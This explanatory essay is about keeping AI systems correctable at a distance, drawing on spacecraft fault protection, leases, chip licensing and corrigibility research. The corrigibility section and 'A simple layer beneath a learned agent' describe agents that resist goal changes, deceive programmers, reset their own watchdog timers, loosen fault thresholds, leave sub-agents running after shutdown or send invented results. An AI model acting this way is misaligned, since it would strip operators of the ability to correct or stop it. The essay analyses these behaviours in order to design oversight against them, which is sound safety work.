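# Keeping AI systems correctable when operators cannot reliably reach them

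## What it means for an AI system to be out of reach and still correctable

An AI system is correctable if the people responsible for it can still change what it does after it has started work, for example by stopping it, giving it a different plan or replacing its goal. This is usually easy for a program on a computer in the next room, but much harder when the system is on Mars, behind a radio jammer, deep under water or on servers that belong to somebody else. Spacecraft engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Since the 2010s, researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have also asked whether a capable system would let people correct it even if they could reach it.

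NASA's Voyager 1 shows how distance makes a system difficult to reach. The probe left Earth in September 1977 and has travelled farther than any other human-made object. On 14 November 2026, the mission team learned that it had stopped sending science and engineering data (NASA, 2026, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*). Its carrier signal, the steady radio tone onto which a spacecraft encodes data, still arrived but carried no data (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). Four days later, the probe passed one light-day from Earth, the distance light travels in 24 hours. NASA could confirm the crossing only the following day, when the probe's signal reached California (Boucher, 2026, *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth*). A message now takes a day to reach the probe, and the reply takes another day to return, so "we can't do anything fast", as project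 manager Suzanne Dodd put it. On 27 November, NASA reported no change (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*).

Voyager 1's computers date from the 1970s and execute the commands they receive, so it is not an AI system in any modern sense. It is a useful first case because distance, age and a faint signal make it hard for the team to repair, but the machine does not resist correction.

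The *operator* of a system is the person or body entitled to instruct, change or stop it, in this case NASA's Voyager team. *Reach* is the operator's practical ability to observe the system and get an instruction to it in time. It depends on the *command link*, the channel that carries instructions out, and on *telemetry*, the reports the system sends back about its state and actions. In November 2026 the Voyager team had lost its telemetry. It could infer little from the carrier signal alone except that the transmitter worked and the antenna still pointed at Earth.

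*Intervention capacity* is the ability to change a system's goals or actions before the harm in question happens. Operators can have it even with very poor reach. In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending a steady signal without usable data. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reports that the source appeared to be one of three onboard computers, the one that packages data for transmission. The team restored normal science operations by June 2024. Each exchange with the probe takes about two days, so those seven months left time for about a hundred. The team could take that long because the delay lost data but hurt nobody. Conversely, operators with a perfect view and an instant link have no intervention capacity if the system does not comply.

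### Cooperation with correction

*Corrigibility* is the property of cooperating with operators' attempts to correct, change or shut down the system. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015) and argued that it needs deliberate design. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected value of some measure U, and its programmers then discover that they should have given it a different measure, U\*. If they make the change, the agent's later actions will serve U\*, and U will probably come out lower. Because the agent ranks outcomes only by U before the change, it has reason to prevent it. Explaining the mistake does not help, because an agent that fully understands that its programmers meant U\* still ranks outcomes by U. It may even have reason to deceive them about which measure it is following.

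This is an argument about idealised maximisers, and it leaves open how far any real system behaves that way. Soares and colleagues grant that anyone can make a simple program stop at the press of a button. Trouble starts when the agent is capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button or building further agents that have no button. They ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

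1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It keeps itself open to correction and shutdown, including when it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

None of the proposals that they examined met all their conditions, even for the small problem of a single shutdown button.

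Distance makes some of these requirements harder to meet. An engineer in a laboratory who doubts a system's report can go and look, but an operator who has only telemetry has nothing to check it against, so deception becomes easier and more damaging. If the shutdown mechanism of a distant system breaks, no technician will find the fault on the next inspection, and operators may have to rely on the system itself to fix or report it.

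The fourth requirement matters wherever a system can delegate. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal by Russell and LaVictoire that builds on the 2015 paper, describes an automated scientist that runs on several computers. When its operators tell it to shut down, it does so safely, but its sub-agents do not obey the command and keep running the laboratories. The proposal also distinguishes corrigibility from having good values. A robot that has learned to relieve human suffering might ignore its latest instruction and set off for a distant humanitarian crisis. It would then be beyond its operators' control, even though many people would admire its motive.

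### Four ways of losing reach

Delay is the easiest to measure, because no signal travels faster than light. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* provides the one-way times below, and doubling them gives the shortest possible wait between sending a question and receiving its answer.

| Destination | One-way signal time | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the orbits | 6 to 44 minutes |
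| Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.24 years | about 8.5 years |

Operators don't steer Mars rovers in real time. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the picture on the operator's screen is 22 minutes old, and a command to brake takes another 22 minutes to arrive. In those 44 minutes, a rover moving at 4 centimetres a second travels more than 100 metres.

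Contact can also be intermittent. A drone may be only two kilometres from its pilot, with negligible signal delay, but a jammer can still block every command by flooding the drone's receiver with noise. The pilot cannot know whether the block will last seconds or the rest of the flight, and the drone's software cannot easily distinguish a jammed link from a pilot who has nothing to send. Scheduled gaps are easier to plan for, because operators can calculate when a satellite that drops below the horizon will return.

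Low bandwidth is a different handicap, and submerged vehicles are the standard example. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so these vehicles usually communicate by sound, at low data rates. The Voyager 1 spacecraft also has a slow link, which the defence news site 19FortyFive puts at about 160 bits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph takes nearly 14 hours to send. An order to stop needs only a few bits and can be sent almost at once, but the evidence an operator needs to decide whether to send it may be too large for the link.

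Finally, the operator may lack physical or administrative access. Suppose that a company publishes the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and someone else runs a copy on their own machines. The company can release a corrected version, but it cannot log in to those machines to install it or cut their power, however close or well connected they are. Even an owner can face a milder version of this problem when a program runs across many machines in different places on global networks. Russell and LaVictoire call the common intuition that people can always unplug a program misleading in such cases.

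AI computing in orbit combines several of these handicaps, and it already happens on a small scale. *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced on 30 October that Google had received the first AI response from one of its data-centre chips in orbit. *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google sent a prompt to the onboard model, Gemma 4, while the satellite passed over a ground station, and that the satellite sent back the answer as it flew over Svalbard in Norway. The satellite can power only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. If the chips withstand heat and radiation, Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

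Others are preparing for far larger numbers. The Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator for radio and satellites, has authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reported on 1 December that Nvidia has worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin AI computing platform for space.

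At those altitudes a signal from directly below arrives in two to three milliseconds, so delay is not a problem. The remaining obstacles are that operators lose contact between passes over ground stations, though laser links between satellites could shorten those gaps, and that nobody can physically reach the satellites. Radiation can also flip bits in a chip's memory and corrupt data without warning, so an orbiting system's software could change without anybody having decided to change it. A prototype that runs for 20 minutes at a time hardly poses a control problem, but a large constellation that runs all day might. Even then, operators who can relay commands through neighbouring satellites would have better reach than NASA has to anything near Mars.

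### The chain that every correction must complete

Whatever the obstacle, a correction has to pass through the same steps. The operator must notice that something is wrong, decide what to do about it and send an instruction. The system must receive the instruction and authenticate it, meaning check that it really comes from someone entitled to give it. The system must then accept it, and the change must take effect. All of this has to happen before the damage becomes permanent:

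$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{receive}} + t_{\text{accept}} + t_{\text{effect}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the fault to irreversible harm. The time to notice includes the wait for the next report and the report's travel time. The time to send includes any wait for a transmission slot and the instruction's travel time. The inequality also covers resistance by the system. If an agent refuses a valid instruction, $t_{\text{accept}}$ is infinite, and no improvement in the other terms can make up for it.

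Suppose a spacecraft 12 light-minutes away develops a fault 8 hours before its next downlink, its scheduled transmission to Earth. The report is sent after 8 hours and travels for 12 minutes, the operators need 4 hours to decide, and their command travels back for 12 minutes. If the remaining steps take no time, the command arrives 12 hours 24 minutes after the fault. That is soon enough if the fault takes two days to do lasting damage, but far too late if it takes ten minutes. A better ground team could not prevent the faster damage, which would be complete two minutes before anyone on Earth could learn of the fault. Even with unbroken contact and an instant decision, the command would arrive 24 minutes after the fault because of the travel time in each direction.

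The example is also optimistic because it assumes that the first command works. If it fails and each new attempt takes the same 12 hours 24 minutes, the operators get three attempts within the two days; a fourth would arrive after 49 hours 36 minutes. Careful operators also deliberately use some of these rounds for checks. In an earlier Voyager 1 incident, the probe's fault protection appeared to have switched it to a fainter transmitter that it had not used to contact Earth since 1981. NASA engineers first had to find the signal. They then sent a command to confirm that this transmitter worked, because they did not want to risk turning the stronger one back on before they knew what had triggered the switch.

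$T_{\text{harm}}$ is often the term operators know least well. They can calculate signal times to the second, but they usually have to guess how long a fault will stay harmless. For a remote system, irreversible harm also includes losing the link. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates Voyager, told Foust that a diaphragm in a fuel tank is breaking up and could disable the probe's thrusters. The thrusters keep the antenna pointed at Earth, and if they failed, operators probably could not correct later faults, however slowly those faults developed.

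### Stopping, replanning and changing the objective

The content of the instruction matters as well. An operator can stop an action, change a plan or change an objective. For example, an operator might order a Mars rover to halt, to approach the same rock from the other side, or to give up on rocks and look for ice.

Stopping a system takes less information than any other correction, both in the message and in what the operator must know. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction". But it helps only if the stopped state is safe. A rover that halts on level ground can sit there for days, but a drone that cuts its motors in flight falls.

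To change a system's plan, the operator must know roughly what situation the system is in, which may not be possible when telemetry is late or sparse. By the time a new route reaches a rover, for example, the rover may no longer be where the route begins. Changing the plan also does not change the goal. If the goal is wrong, a capable agent can follow the new route and still pursue that goal, and the operator will have to intervene repeatedly.

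Changing the objective deals with that but creates other difficulties. It requires a *revisable objective*, one that an authorised party can change after deployment. The incentive argument about U and U\* applies most strongly here, because the instruction replaces the standard by which the agent would judge it. A wrong or forged instruction also does the most lasting damage here, since it shapes everything the system does afterwards. Russell and LaVictoire therefore want an agent to establish that a command comes from its authorised operator and that nobody is coercing the operator into giving it.

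Four design approaches work on different parts of the inequality. Spacecraft engineers protect the command link first, so that even a damaged system can still receive orders. For instance, they use a *command-loss timer*, an onboard clock that triggers a *fallback*, or built-in emergency behaviour, if no valid command arrives before it runs out. A second approach has the system stop or withdraw when contact fails, which delays the harm rather than speeding up the correction. One way to do this is with a *lease*, a permission to act that expires unless the operator renews it. A third approach fixes the objective before departure, which gives up later revision but also leaves no channel through which an intruder could change the objective. Corrigibility researchers try to build agents that assist correction, and they use simple models to work out when an agent should wait for its operator.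 In one such model, the *off-switch game*, an AI chooses between acting, switching itself off and letting a human decide.

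## Protecting the command link first: the practice of spacecraft engineers

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the California laboratory that built the Voyager probes and operates them for NASA, assume that every spacecraft will eventually suffer a fault that nobody foresaw. They design it to survive, keep its receiver working and wait until people on Earth have found out what happened, rather than trying to equip it with a fix for every possible fault.

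Spacecraft engineers use *fault protection* to mean the hardware, software and procedures that detect faults and respond to them. According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a practice document based on missions such as Voyager and Cassini, the onboard system's main job after a fault is to reach "a safe, commandable state" that it can hold for a reasonable time, typically two weeks. Onboard software handles a fault only if controllers on the ground cannot practically respond, or if the fault needs action in less than two weeks. Controllers handle all other faults, and in every case they diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation. In the inequality for a timely correction, the safe state extends $T_{\text{harm}}$ to about two weeks, which leaves time for slow deliberation and a few failed attempts.

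Engineers call this state *safe mode*. To enter it, a spacecraft drops its current list of stored commands, switches off nonessential equipment, turns to an orientation that keeps its temperature within limits and puts its radio into a known configuration. These aims can conflict, so JPL ranks them: first the hardware, then the uplink (the command link from Earth), then the downlink. The uplink comes second because a spacecraft with a frozen receiver cannot receive commands. The uplink must still work in the long run, but JPL tolerates a missing downlink after some failures.

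The current edition of JPL's *Design Principles* (JPL, 2025) still requires a ground-commandable safe mode on every mission, whatever its budget. A spacecraft's response to a fault must not leave it wasting fuel or failing to respond to its operators, even if the response restores whatever broke. Once the spacecraft has dropped an ordinary command list, it may not restart the list on its own. JPL also advises controllers to send nothing until they fully understand the event, since a hasty command could do more harm than good.

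Even the strongest advocates of commandability make an exception for critical events, when waiting would lose the mission. A probe arriving at Saturn must fire its engine at the right moment or fly past for good. If it entered safe mode at that moment, the hardware would survive but the probe would miss Saturn. JPL therefore ranks completing such an event above the spacecraft's safety until the event is over.

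### How a command-loss timer works

Safe mode is of little use if the spacecraft cannot receive commands. A receiver may fail, an antenna may point the wrong way, or a mistaken command may switch off a radio. The spacecraft's software has no direct way to distinguish a dead receiver from a week in which controllers sent nothing. Controllers therefore agree to send commands regularly, and the software uses a command-loss timer to treat a long silence as a fault. Every week, controllers send each Voyager probe a command that resets its timer, according to Ludwig and Taylor in *Voyager Telecommunications*.

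Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes the version on Cassini, which reached Saturn in 2004:

1. A counter in the main computer's software runs down, second by second, from a starting value of several days. Every command from Earth sets it back to the start.
2. If the counter reaches zero, the software assumes that the spacecraft can no longer receive commands.
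3. The software selects a spare oscillator, which supplies the radio's reference frequency, and puts the spacecraft into safe mode with its main antenna towards the Sun. Seen from Saturn, Earth stays within about 6 degrees of the Sun, so this also turns the spacecraft roughly towards Earth.
4. Nothing further happens for 15 hours, while controllers try to get a command through.
5. The software then exchanges radio units for their spares and tries other antennas and attitudes, one group of changes at a time. It pauses for five to seven hours after each group, roughly enough for two exchanges of signals with Earth.
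6. After about 5 days and 20 hours, control passes to the second main computer, which works through the same list. The cycle repeats until a command arrives. The spacecraft then keeps the configuration that worked and resets the timer.

The pauses between swaps are as important as the swaps themselves. Cassini's signals took well over an hour to travel one way, so a spacecraft that tried its spares in quick succession could switch away from the one working configuration before the controllers' command arrived.

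Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that engineers design every fault response except the command-loss response to disable itself eventually, so that a false alarm cannot keep it running forever. The command-loss response probably repeats endlessly because operators on the ground can take over when any other response stops, but nobody can take over if this one stops while the receiver is dead.

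The timer's length is a trade-off. With a short timer, a harmless gap in commands triggers a series of swaps between healthy units, each of which carries some risk. But if the timer is long, a spacecraft that can't receive commands waits days before it tries anything. A week suits a probe in empty space because little can go wrong there in that time, but it would be far too long for a drone.

### Layers, restarts and remote repairs

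The command-loss response runs on the main computer, so it cannot work if that computer has no power. JPL therefore builds fault protection in layers. Each subsystem fixes the faults it can without disturbing the others, a system-wide layer handles faults that affect the whole spacecraft, and operators on the ground handle the rest.

Morgan's example is a short circuit in one of Cassini's three generators. The power subsystem first isolates all three, cuts off non-essential equipment, restores the voltage and turns the essential units back on, including the main computer. Only after that, the system-wide layer reconnects the healthy generators and puts the spacecraft into safe mode. This works only if a fault stays where it starts. JPL requires larger missions to build each electronic subsystem, and each spare unit, so that its internal faults cannot spread.

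Engineers treat software in a similar way. A watchdog timer restarts a program that fails to report progress. But if the error is in memory that survives the restart, it will come back. JPL handles this by restarting repeatedly, preserving less information each time, until the computer reaches a known, tested configuration. The last fallback is a minimal version of the software that can do little more than keep the vehicle safe and accept commands. Some missions have carried such a version that runs without the file system. Designers often keep the first start-up code in read-only memory so later updates cannot damage it.

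Most of the remaining software has to be changeable, since nobody can bring a spacecraft back for repairs. JPL keeps this software locked against accidental changes, and controllers must deliberately enable writing before they modify it. They are supposed to review and test an update as rigorously as the original code, including a run on a ground testbed. The radio standards are much stricter about undetected corruption than about lost commands, which controllers can send again. Up to one block of command data in a thousand may fail to get through, but fewer than one in a billion may arrive corrupted without detection.

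Cassini's engineers changed its fault protection in flight. Once the tour of Saturn began, the spacecraft needed three course corrections per orbit, and a two-week recovery could have let it drift off course. The team added a response that switched to the high-gain antenna one hour after safe mode began, which raised the command rate from about 8 to 250 bits per second and the telemetry rate from 5 to 1,896. Later they wrote a routine to handle cosmic rays that kept tripping the spacecraft's 192 power switches.

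Cassini's safe mode ran six times between 1998 and 2010. Morgan gives the causes:

| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | The spare star tracker was out of line with the main one |
| January 1999 | An attitude-control setting was too sensitive |
| May 2001 | Operators left a telemetry setting out of a command list |
| May 2003 | Operators left a pointing instruction out of a command list |
| September 2007 | A cosmic ray caused a radio amplifier to switch off |
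| November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command from Earth |

None of these problems came from a worn-out part, and two were operator errors. The 1995 practice does not require fault protection to guard against operator errors, but fault protection worked on these two because it responds to symptoms, such as a loss of pointing or an unexpected computer reset, which are much the same whatever caused them. This is good evidence for the engineers' view, because the software only had to detect trouble and give people a chance to work out the cause.

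### What happened when contact failed

Voyager 2 came close to losing its command link less than a year after launch. In April 1978 its controllers sent no command for a week, so a timer ran out and the software switched from the main receiver to the spare, which had a faulty capacitor. The software then switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. About a week later the timer ran out again, and the software selected the damaged spare, the only receiver left. NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) traced the main receiver's failure to screws that were too long and let metal touch poorly insulated areas.

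Voyager 2's receiver could follow a signal only within a very narrow band of frequencies, and changes in the spacecraft's temperature shifted that band by more than its own width. *Voyager Mission Telecommunication Firsts* reports that engineers modelled the drift and continuously adjusted their transmission frequency to match it. They compensated in the sending step of the correction chain for a fault in the receiving step. Voyager 2 still needs these procedures.

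A false alarm started this episode, which counts partly against the timer. But the same timer switched the spacecraft back to the only receiver that could still pick up commands, and nobody on Earth could have commanded that switch.

The team also prepared for the loss of the second receiver. They loaded a backup plan that would make a minimum set of observations at Jupiter and Saturn and send the data to Earth without further commands. After the Jupiter encounter, they replaced it with a plan for Saturn and Uranus (*Backup Mission Load*). For the interstellar phase, the *Voyager 30 Year Plan* also calls for an onboard sequence that continues operations if the probe can no longer receive commands. Such a plan saves part of the mission but doesn't restore the engineers' ability to correct the spacecraft.

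Faulty commands sent to Voyager 2 on 21 July 2023 turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, though its receiver was working as well as it could. At the probe's distance of 19.9 billion kilometres, this shifted the centre of its beam by almost 700 million kilometres. A much smaller error would have made the beam miss Earth. WBHM's *A broken thruster jeopardized Voyager 1, but engineers executed a remote fix* quotes an estimate that half a degree makes Voyager 1's beam miss by the distance between Earth and the Sun. Voyager 2 also has a low-gain antenna with a much broader beam, but has been too far from Earth to use it since the 1980s.

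JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) describes two ways to restore contact with Voyager 2. The spacecraft resets its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October. The team did not want to wait, so the ground station at Canberra "shouted" a command towards the misaligned antenna, although they warned that this might not work. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive. Data began to reach Earth again on 4 August, 37 hours after the command was sent and 14 days after the mistake. The automatic reset would have come 86 days after the mistake, and it would probably have worked too, because the bad command had left the reset schedule intact.

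Controllers lost contact with the Viking 1 Mars lander in November 1982 after they sent it new battery-charging software. The update overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna, and months of attempts to restore contact failed. A similar mistake ended the mission of Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter that stopped communicating in November 2006. JPL cites this loss as its reason for discouraging commands that write directly to memory. It recommends that controllers instead call a software function that makes the change.

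In each of these cases the spacecraft accepted and carried out a valid command. Obeying it did not protect the spacecraft, because the command was wrong and blocked the next one. JPL now requires safeguards against commands that are correct in themselves but would, at the wrong time, jeopardise the ability to send more. It also requires two independent commands or actions before any mission-critical event in flight, such as a descent to a planet's surface.

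Voyager 1's loss of usable data in 2023–24 was easier to survive because the controllers could still send instructions. A memory chip had failed in the computer that packages data, but a different computer receives and executes commands. The controllers moved the affected code to other parts of the memory. They had no detailed simulation of the processor, and in a passage quoted by EEJournal, the engineers say they checked the new code "by inspection only" before sending it. Readable engineering data returned in April 2024.

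That was a gamble by JPL's present standards, which call for a testbed. It was probably less risky than it sounds, because an error in code that only formats data would most likely have left the command path open for another attempt. When Voyager 1 later switched to its fainter transmitter, the uplink again kept working, and NASA's team used it to restore the main transmitter.

Sometimes the fallback fails. STEREO-B, one of a pair of NASA solar observatories, was due to pass behind the Sun in early 2015 and spend months out of contact. Its command-loss timer would restart the spacecraft after three days without contact, so the team tested the restart while they could still reach it. On 1 October 2014 the timer expired and the restart began as planned, but STEREO-B then sent only a faint signal before going silent. Engineers concluded that a rotation sensor had probably failed and given false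 readings, which caused the spacecraft to put itself into a spin. They regained contact in August 2016, lost it again about a month later and stopped trying to recover it in 2018.

The timer worked as designed, but the state it led to was not safe. STEREO-B shows why JPL wants a spacecraft to tolerate a further fault while it is already in safe mode. It also shows how hard it is to test a fallback on the only copy of a system. Without the rehearsal, the same fault might have appeared while the spacecraft was behind the Sun and nobody was monitoring it.

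Galaxy 15, an Intelsat communications satellite, had the opposite problem. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands, but its transmitters stayed on. It drifted along the ring of orbital positions that such satellites share and threatened to interfere with its neighbours' signals. Its operators knew where it was and could reach it with a signal in about an eighth of a second, but no command took effect. In December the satellite lost its orientation and its battery ran down. The loss of power reset its electronics, and it began to accept commands again. For more than eight months, the most accessible spacecraft in these cases had also been the least correctable. From the outside, a receiver or computer that fails to act on any command produces the same result as an agent that refuses them, in that $t_{\text{accept}}$ has no limit until something other than a command intervenes.

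### Sending goals instead of commands

Controllers had given all these spacecraft explicit commands. In May 1999, NASA tried software called Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as taking pictures for navigation and running the ion engine during certain periods, and worked out the steps itself. One part made a schedule, a second carried it out, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults and propose repairs.

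The experiment began on 17 May. The next day the agent failed to switch off the ion engine at the time set in its own schedule. Controllers noticed that the engine was still running, stopped the agent and traced the problem to a rare timing error that had left two processes in the program waiting for each other (a deadlock). On 21 May they gave the agent a new, shorter set of goals, and it completed the remaining tests, including the repair of several simulated faults.

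Every step of the correction chain worked. The planner did not have to weigh the order to stop against its other goals, and the ordinary flight software was still there to take over. This is encouraging but limited evidence for the engineers' view. Remote Agent could reason about valves, cameras and engines, but it had no model of its controllers and could not have formed a plan to avoid them. It also failed by getting stuck, which fault protection handles well.

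AI has since become more capable at planning, though people still approve the important plans. In December 2025, JPL engineers used Anthropic's model Claude to choose the waypoints for two drives by the Mars rover Perseverance, each more than 200 metres long. Claude worked on Earth from images of the terrain. The engineers reviewed the route, ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and sent them over the usual link. On Mars, the rover's own navigation software steers around obstacles between waypoints, and an onboard scheduler can move activities when one finishes early or the battery holds more charge than expected. Operators still choose the activities and set the limits on this software.

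This arrangement keeps the learned model away from the command link. If Claude proposes a bad route, someone can reject it before it leaves Earth. But this only works when a mission can wait for that review, and engineers usually put a capable agent on board because the mission can't wait.

### A simple layer beneath a learned agent

The main objection to relying on spacecraft practice is that its rules work because the hardware does not reason about them. Cassini's timer could do nothing but count down. If engineers replaced the main computer's software with a capable agent that pursued a goal, Soares and colleagues' argument about U and U\* would apply, and the agent would achieve nothing while in safe mode. If it could write to the right parts of the memory, it might reset the timer with its own commands or loosen the thresholds so that nothing counted as a fault, all without damaging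 the radio. It could also declare one critical event after another, because finishing the job takes priority over the spacecraft's safety during such events.

JPL's 1995 practice does not require protection against sabotage and usually does not require it against design errors. An agent with the wrong goal is a design error that can behave like sabotage. JPL's engineers also make no special provision for independent faults that occur at the same time, because such coincidences are rare. That is reasonable for cosmic rays and worn parts, but an agent trying to disable the main receiver and its spare could disable both at once.

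How much weight this deserves depends on whether real agents have such incentives and can act on them. We cannot tell from the spacecraft record, because none of these systems could resist correction.

The engineers' best reply is to keep the agent from serving as the main computer and run it more like a scientific instrument, which fault protection may switch off at any time. JPL already wants fault protection to work without instruments or their data. Control engineers use a related design called *runtime assurance*, in which a complex controller runs the system and a simple, well-tested one takes over when the system leaves agreed limits. The simple layer would not need a model of the agent to manage power, temperature, pointing and the receiver, or to run the command-loss timer.

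But the separation has to be real, and that is demanding:

- The layer needs its own computer and memory, which the agent cannot write to, and a switch that cuts the agent's power. The agent must have no such switch for the layer.
- Commands must go from the receiver to the layer first. The layer has to check for itself that they come from an authorised operator, and only those commands may reset the timer.
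- The layer needs some sensors of its own. If it learns the battery level only from the agent, the agent can decide when it sees a fault.
- Thrusters and antenna motors must follow the layer when the two disagree, and the layer needs a reserve of fuel and battery charge that the agent cannot spend.
- Only operators may change the fault thresholds or declare a critical event. JPL already wants operators to be able to lock their fault-protection settings against any change made on board, but for cheaper missions this is only a recommendation. With a learned agent on board it would have to be compulsory.
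- The system must be able to reach a safe state without the agent's help.

The last condition is easy to meet in open space, where a probe can face the Sun and wait. It is much harder to meet during a landing, or for any vehicle that only the agent can control. In those cases, cutting off the agent may cause the harm that the layer is meant to prevent.

Keeping the fault-protection layer simple is also hard. Cassini's engineers added new fault responses in flight for good reasons, but each one gave the layer more to do and more ways to misfire. Engineers would face much stronger pressure to expand a layer that had to recognise subtle misbehaviour by a learned agent. At some point the layer would need judgement comparable to the agent's, and operators might then need protection from the layer itself.

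A simple layer can detect silence, low voltage or an antenna that points the wrong way, but not an agent that keeps the battery charged and the antenna on Earth while it pursues the wrong goal or sends back invented results. The layer still lets operators stop such an agent if they find out in time. It works only on the machine it is built into, so stopping an agent that can copy itself to other computers requires a layer beneath each of them. Engineers can build the layer into a single spacecraft before launch, but the developer of a model whose weights are public cannot control what the other machines contain.

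## Stopping or withdrawing when contact is lost

A simple protective layer cannot evaluate what a learned agent is doing, but it can measure the time since the last valid message from an operator. A timer is therefore enough to enforce the blunt rule that a system's permission to act expires when nobody can supervise it. The argument for this rule is that operators give a system authority on the understanding that they can revoke it. They can't do so once the link fails, and a mistake they could have stopped with one command may continue until contact is restored.

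Under this rule, anything that blocks the link also stops a faulty system, because the system needs operators' permission to continue, whereas a system that runs until operators order it to stop would keep running. In the inequality for a timely correction, the time left on the permission replaces the sending and receiving steps.

Cassini's command-loss timer also responded to a lack of commands, but it made the spacecraft search for a working radio. Designers can, and probably should, make a system both stop and try to restore contact, because operators cannot recover a system that stops and never listens again.

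### Five fallbacks and what they assume

"Stopping" covers several quite different behaviours, and each relies on something about the world around the system.

| Fallback | What the system does | What it assumes about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends its activity where it is | The spot is safe to occupy, and others can get round the system or do without it |
| Hold | Circles, hovers or keeps its position | The space stays clear, and contact returns before the fuel or battery runs out |
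| Return | Goes back to a known place | The route is open, navigation still works, and the destination is safe to approach |
| Finish the approved task | Does what an operator last approved, then stops | The facts behind the approval still hold |
| Continue freely | Picks new tasks that serve its goal | Nothing will come up that needs an operator |

Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop when they lose contact. A program halfway through moving money between two accounts must first complete the transfer or undo it. Returning is often the natural choice for a drone, but a jammer that blocks its command link may also overpower the weak satellite signals it uses to navigate.

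Whether a system should finish its task after losing contact depends on how quickly the approval goes out of date. Voyager 2 had a backup plan to observe Jupiter and Saturn without further commands, which was workable because the planets' motions are predictable. An order to attack a truck may be out of date within a minute if the truck stops beside a school.

Small drones usually combine several fallbacks. A typical consumer model hovers for a few seconds in case the signal comes back, climbs to a preset height, flies back to its takeoff point and lands. If it has also lost satellite navigation, it generally descends where it is.

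Aviation rules let operators decide much of what an aircraft does when it loses its control link, and focus on limiting the danger to everyone else. In the United States, the pilot of a small drone must make sure that it poses no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. EU product rules for several classes of small drone require a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less risk to third parties. Larger remotely piloted aircraft fly a lost-link route that their operators plan in advance. In the US, they can also transmit a dedicated transponder code, 7400, to tell air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost the link, so that the controllers can move other traffic out of the way. It matters more here that everyone knows the fallback in advance than that it is sophisticated.

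### Leases

A lease is the standard way for engineers to make a permission expire. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced the idea to distributed computing in 1989 to solve a problem with file servers. A server lets other computers keep copies of a file so that they can read it quickly. If someone then wants to change the file, the server has to withdraw the old copies first, but one of the computers may have crashed or dropped off the network, and the server cannot tell which. With leases it works like this:

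1. The server grants each computer the right to use its copy for a fixed term, often only seconds.
2. A computer that still needs the copy asks for a renewal before the term ends.
3. When someone wants to change the file, the server asks the current leaseholders to give up their copies.
4. If one of them does not answer, the server waits until that lease has run out and then makes the change.

The server never has to determine what happened to the silent computer. But the scheme works only if both sides agree on the time. A leaseholder with a slow clock may keep using its copy after the lease has expired by the server's clock, so engineers add a margin for clock error. A program can also check its lease, freeze for a minute because its machine is busy, then resume and act on a permission that has since expired. To prevent this, engineers number the leases and have the storage system reject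 any request that carries an old number. Because the storage system does the blocking, it matters much less whether the program stops on time.

The same applies to AI systems. An agent that checks its own lease can miscount, or decide that the task is too important to interrupt, so the clock should run in the separate protective layer that can cut the agent off.

Some proposals would build such a layer into AI chips. Under *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it holds an up-to-date licence, which a regulator signs with a cryptographic key. In 2024, James Petrie published a design that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. He judged from public documentation that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. He acknowledged that people with physical access could attack the hardware, though perhaps not cheaply or reliably across thousands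 of chips.

Licence renewal would give someone some control over computers that a model's developer cannot log in to, which better communications or a better-behaved model cannot provide. The control is crude because the licence applies to the chip, not the model. To stop one runaway copy, a regulator would have to know which chips it was running on, and would also shut down everything else running on them. Chips without the licensing mechanism would keep working.

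### How long a lease should last

Suppose that an operator contacts a remote system every hour to renew its lease, and that each contact fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the lease lapses after three misses in a row, the chance that a sound system loses its permission in any given window of three contacts is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

If the lease lapses after six misses, the chance of missing all six renewals in a window is $0.1^6 = 0.000001$. The longer lease is a thousand times less likely to stop the system by accident. But if the operator decides to revoke permission just after a renewal and cannot get a direct order through, the system runs for six more hours instead of three.

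One in a thousand sounds rarer than it is, because a new window begins every hour. If contacts fail with probability $p$, the average number of contacts before the first run of $k$ misses is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}$$

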